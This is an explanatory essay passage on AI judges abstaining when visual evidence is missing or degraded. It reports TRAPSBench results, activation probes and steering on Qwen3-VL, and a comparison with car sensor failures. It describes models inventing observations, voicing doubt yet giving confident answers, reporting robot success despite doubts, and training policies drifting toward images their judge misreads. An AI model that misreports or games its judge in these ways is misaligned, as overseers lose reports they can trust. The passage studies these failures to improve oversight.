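Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstain more readily when evidence is absent than when it is degraded or contradictory. In the latter cases, the models try to reconcile what remains. Moderate fog would degrade the evidence, so a judge might abstain on a solid white frame but still give a verdict on a grey smudge, where a wrong verdict is just as possible.

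Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used simulated physics to make closely matched pairs of videos. In one pair, a ball's path is visible in the first video and a wall hides the outcome in the second. In others, the second video ends before a chaotic motion settles. They also asked unanswerable questions about videos that were perfectly clear. Their score is

score = accuracy × max(0, share of unanswerable declined − share of answerable declined)

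A model that always declines or never declines scores 0. Some results for 16 models are below. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention abstention, while the guided prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
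| Gemini 2.5 Flash, guided | 65% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, guided | 72% | 83% | 4.2% | 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro, ordinary | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 |
| GPT-5 Pro, guided | 71% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.447 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, ordinary | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, guided | 46% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.215 |

The best score with the ordinary prompt was 0.292, and the more accurate models were not the best at abstaining. Adding a single instruction helped the larger models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 53 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and only about 3 points more of the answerable ones. Cai and colleagues had less success telling judges to be conservative, which made them reject right and wrong answers alike. The instruction may have worked better here because "I don't know" was an available answer,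 or because the simulated videos make missing evidence unusually obvious. Gemma, a small model, was so cautious that it also declined a quarter of the answerable questions.

These averages include questions that are unanswerable because of their wording, and those are easier for models. In one separate run with the ordinary prompt, no model declined more than 24% of the questions about videos where a wall hid the outcome. That run gave noticeably lower rates for some models than the three runs used for the table, so the exact figures are uncertain.

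Pramono and colleagues then looked inside the models for a signal that could support abstaining. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable from unanswerable videos, and its AUROC reached 0.91 at best on kinds of video it had not been trained on. The classifier might partly detect the wall, or the early ending, rather than the lack of evidence, although testing it on other kinds of video reduces that worry. The researchers could also make the model abstain more or less often by shifting one layer's activations along the direction that separates the two groups. The direction for hidden evidence worked across different scenes, while the one for chaotic motion worked only in its own scenes.

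So the model often contains the information that evidence is missing, but its answer doesn't reflect it. In the sampled cases, 87% to 99% of wrong answers to unanswerable questions included invented observations. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in 24% of the reasoning behind such answers but still gave a definite answer. Similarly, Gemma mentioned doubtful points about robot videos and then reported success.

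The simplest fix for an overseer is to let the judge answer "cannot tell" and instruct it when to do so. An overseer with access to the judge's internals could also use a classifier on its activations as a second check. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that models will need training designed for abstention, rather than better prompts or more agents, to abstain well, and their results support this for degraded evidence. Both benchmarks test models on answering questions rather than judging answers, and the strongest models they tested are now a generation old. A judge also sees a policy's confident answer along with the image, which could make it less willing to abstain than these models were.

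### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Many cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, an advantage judges lack, so when fog degrades one sensor, another may still work. A typical judge is more like Tesla's camera-only system, which is under investigation for crashes in reduced visibility, than like Waymo's.

Car crashes are also hard to miss. US rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve driving automation, and those reports prompted the Tesla investigation. Even so, NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. When a judge wrongly accepts "the crossing is empty", the error only adds a mislabelled image to a dataset or slightly increases a reward. No law requires anyone to report it, and the developer may not notice until a later model does badly in fog, after millions more verdicts. Without an equivalent of crash reports,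 people would have to check random samples of verdicts regularly to find these errors.

A policy in training can also drift towards the images its judge misreads, as some of the robots described earlier did. Driving tests have no equivalent of this, because fog doesn't thicken where a car's detector is weakest. An overseer who borrowed only their methods would test the judge once, before training, and miss the drift.

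A judge can usually abstain more safely than a car can. A car in sudden fog has a few seconds to slow down, warn the driver or stop, and stopping on a busy road is itself dangerous. A judge that filters a dataset can leave a frame unscored for a week with almost no harm, and a training run can pause while someone labels more foggy images. For most judges, abstaining does so little harm that an overseer can set the threshold far more cautiously than a car maker could.
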